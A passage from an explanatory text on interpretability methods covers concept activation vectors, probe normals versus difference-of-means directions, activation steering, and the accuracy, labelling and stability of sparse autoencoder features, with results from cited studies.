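Researchers therefore try to give the normal as a whole a meaning. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this with examples. To represent "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. Kim and colleagues called the normal to the classifier's hyperplane a *concept activation vector*. The label "striped" comes from the analyst who chose the photographs. For some concepts, 30 photographs were enough.

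Any two sets of photographs produce a normal, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless normals, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs and rejected concepts whose results were inconsistent. In one layer, this removed "dotted", which had seemed important for recognising zebras.

Another check is to look at the cases that score highest. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. This check can also show that a direction is mislabelled. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, then ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. Punctuation scored highest. In the training data, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so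 the probe had at least partly learned to detect full stops.

A direction can also get its meaning from what happens when activations move along it. Write a for an image's activations, h(a) for the network's score for a class, and v for the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The effect of a very small step along v is

sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v,

where ∇h(a) lists how quickly the score changes with each activation. Kim and colleagues report the share of a class's images for which this is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebras, the result is 0.8.

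They applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. One kind of aneurysm had a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. Without having to read any weights, the doctor they consulted could say that she would like the network to give this sign less importance at grade 1.

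Kim and colleagues also tested the main alternative, maps that highlight the important pixels of an image. They trained networks on captioned pictures, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Their concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who saw the pixel maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But they didn't see the concept scores, so the experiment doesn't establish that people understand those any better.

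With language models, researchers often add the vector to the activations and watch what the model writes, which they call *steering*. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown", a direction based on questions the models had failed to answer correctly. The models then declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. The name "unknown" therefore describes the direction's effect well only on questions where the model's wrong answers varied.

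### The best separator may point the wrong way

Training adjusts the normal to separate the classes, which also tilts it away from unrelated variation, as with the suppressors described earlier. The normal can therefore differ from the direction activations move when the concept appears, although these uses of a normal rely on the two being the same.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this in two dimensions. The concept moves a point one step to the right, so its direction is (1, 0). Unrelated noise spreads the points along a sloping line, and weaker noise spreads them equally in all directions. Suppose the line is at 45° to the vertical and the two noises have variances of 1 and 0.1. The formula given earlier for suppressors then gives best weights in the ratio 1 to −0.83, so the normal points 40° away from the concept's direction.

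Scale has a similar effect, because an attribute's weight shrinks when a change of measurement units makes its values larger. If the concept and the normal both point along (1, 1), multiplying the first coordinate by 10 turns the concept to (10, 1) and the normal to (0.1, 1), which are 79° apart. Standardising the activations would prevent this, but Pahde and colleagues say analysts commonly skip this step.

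Pahde and colleagues propose replacing the weights with the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derived. For a yes/no concept, this pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. They tested it on networks that classify skin lesions, after adding a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images so that the networks would learn it as a shortcut. They determined the timestamp's true direction by comparing the same images with and without it. In every layer of one network, VGG16, the difference of averages was closer to that direction than the normal was, but the normal separated the images better.

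They then retrained the networks with a penalty for being sensitive to the supposed timestamp direction. The table shows the accuracy on test images that all had a timestamp.

| Network | No correction | Using a support vector machine's normal | Using the difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet18 | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 54% | 61% |

The correction lowered ResNet18's accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, while the other two networks lost only one or two points. In one test, where ResNet18 estimated age from X-rays of hands and the shortcut was extra brightness, the normal did better, with 73% accuracy against 67% for the difference of averages. Pahde and colleagues suspect that the brightness direction was correlated with signals the network needed. They advise keeping the ordinary normal for detecting whether a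 concept is present, since it better separates examples with the concept from those without it.

Sadeghi and Becker studied the same conflict in language models. They varied the direction gradually with the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes full use of the covariance to separate the classes, while a very large one leaves only Δμ. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to Δμ than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

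The difference of averages was not always the best choice for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports the opposite of the usual pattern. In its experiments on conflicting instructions, the difference of averages separated the cases best but steered badly, scoring 0.16, while the average of four probes scored 0.53.

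The two directions can also be almost identical. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in one model and 0.98 in another. For honesty, it was 0.94 and 0.80, and the 0.80 came from the model in which the classes overlapped most. Knowing that a probe is accurate isn't enough to tell whether its normal is also the direction of the concept.

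### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead rewrites every activation vector as a combination of a few *features*, which researchers hope to name. Single units are hard to name because they often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has units, giving each feature its own direction.

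The autoencoder has two steps:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Here x is the list of activations, z is a much longer list of feature strengths, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature strengths, so most of them become zero. Researchers say a feature "fires" when its strength is above zero.

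Each feature is still a hyperplane, and its row in W₁ is the normal that determines when it fires. Its column in W₂ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. This resembles the distinction between the direction that best detects a concept and the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can fire, keeping only the strongest.

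Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders that turned 2,304 activations of Gemma 2 2B into 73,728 features, with about 80 to 320 active at a time. Even if every feature had a perfect name, 80 features would be 20 times as many as people can hold in mind, by Cowan's estimate. Someone has to select a few features that matter for the question at hand before mental fit improves much.

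### What readable features cost

Kantamneni and colleagues selected features in this way and measured the effect on data fit. They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a place was in Italy. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five methods that used the full activations of Gemma 2 9B, including ordinary logistic regression.

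On average, the probes on sparse features were less accurate than ordinary logistic regression, and they beat it on only 2.2% of the tasks. Probes with fewer features did worse than those with more. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding these probes would help someone who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task. With plenty of data, this person would choose sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results overall. Adding the probes also gave no meaningful improvement when there were few training cases or very unequal classes. When many training labels were wrong, ordinary logistic regression again did better in a direct comparison.

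Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a small advantage for sparse features, using all the tokens of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 tasks. Sparse features that used all the tokens beat ordinary probes on the last token 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% of the time when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, so most of the apparent advantage came from seeing more of the text.

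The loss of accuracy varied greatly between concepts. A single feature detected "living room" with an AUC above 0.99, and another detected basketball players with 0.94. A one-attribute classifier is about as readable as a classifier can be, so here mental fit seems to require almost no loss of accuracy. But when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC of the "living room" feature fell to 0.64, because it fired on the English phrase but not the French one. Someone who knew the feature only by its label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", would have expected it to detect the idea in any language.

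In another case, reducing the classifier to one feature helped. CoLA is a collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on several plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical", such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label for 25%. On these sentences, the single feature matched the corrected labels more often than a probe with 128 features, which did much better than ordinary logistic regression. A classifier with only one weight can learn few of the mistakes in its training labels. However, all three classifiers were about equally accurate on the whole test set, and ordinary logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences.

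Kantamneni and colleagues don't think their results refute sparse autoencoders. They point out that even a network's true features, if anyone could find them, might improve probes only slightly.

### Labels that machines write

According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts that activate a feature and have it write a short label for that feature.

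Some of these labels are wrong. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labeled as being about mathematical and programming notation, scored 0.99 or more on four tasks, three of which were about categories of news. It was apparently responding to the length of the text. A probe made of such features would have excellent data fit and a clear but false description. This is worse for a reader than a list of unnamed weights, because the list doesn't look like an explanation.

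Researchers can test a label much as a simulation task tests a person. They give a language model the label and some new texts, and the model predicts which texts activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for over 32,000 features in each of two autoencoders, using 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Most labels therefore help predict when a feature activates, but a reader who relied on them would often be wrong.

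The choice of texts also affects how much a good score means. If the texts that don't activate a feature are about unrelated subjects, the label "mathematics" may score well even for a feature that responds only to some mathematical terms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore recommends including near misses and checking whether a label fits unrelated features equally well. It also distinguishes between the claims that a feature predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, and that the model uses it to judge sentiment. A label such as "positive sentiment" doesn't show which of these claims has support.

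*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes two methods for evaluating interpretability without verbal labels, which it treats as problematic. With these methods, a badly written label doesn't count against a feature. But people normally rely on the label to understand a feature, so one that does well in these evaluations may still mislead them.

### Different features from the same data

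If an autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features between the two runs and counted a pair as shared if both its normals and its output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder, only 30% were. With nine runs on the small model, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the others.

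Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but many that appeared only once also had high-scoring labels, so a convincing label doesn't show whether another run would have found the feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the older language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's but doesn't contradict it, because the two studies used different models, autoencoder sizes and tests for a match.

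Gerasimov and colleagues then removed features and measured how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions became. Removing unstable features did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely these features fire. Stable features had 4.5 times as many labels with a perfect score as unstable ones. Labels for unstable features were often about spelling or punctuation, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

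Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. But the individual features didn't match from one run to the next, so naming one of them means naming an arbitrary direction. The stable features are safer to interpret, although according to the survey of sparse autoencoders, recurrence doesn't prove that a feature means what its label suggests.

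### Random features and unknown concepts

Korznikov and colleagues make the more basic criticism that a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder's features are real. They invented 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into artificial activations with 100 coordinates, and tested whether four designs of autoencoder could recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

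They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the weights random or close to random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing tasks, and 0.73 against 0.72 on tests of editing a model's knowledge. If nearly random features get such good labels, then good labels don't show that training has found the network's own concepts.

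The result is stronger evidence against the usual tests than against the features, because the autoencoder could still learn a good deal. In the version that came closest to full training, each output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That is far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, but it still lets a direction turn by up to 37°. The normals that determine when the features fire could change freely.

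Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that critics have tested them on the wrong tasks. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know the concept, such as detecting it or steering towards it, while the positive results come from discovering concepts that nobody had specified. The tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues are of the first kind, because each came with labelled examples. Researchers need such labels to train an ordinary probe but not to train an autoencoder.

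*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports this defence with evidence from images. Its autoencoders, trained without concept labels, recovered categories that people had marked in a separate collection of pictures. On almost all measures, they did better than three older ways of breaking down activations. In ecological photographs, they picked out animals' body parts. The test had to use concepts that people already knew, because otherwise there would have been nothing to compare the features with.

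Kantamneni and colleagues saw some of this advantage in their own work. They first noticed the mislabelled sentences in CoLA and the full stops in the ChatGPT texts by looking at sparse features, and only afterwards found that an ordinary probe could have revealed them too. Sparse features can also separate several independent clues, while an ordinary probe gives one direction per question. A readable list of possible clues may help an analyst who doesn't yet know what to ask, even if some labels are wrong, as long as the analyst checks the clues against the texts and uses an ordinary probe for the final classification.
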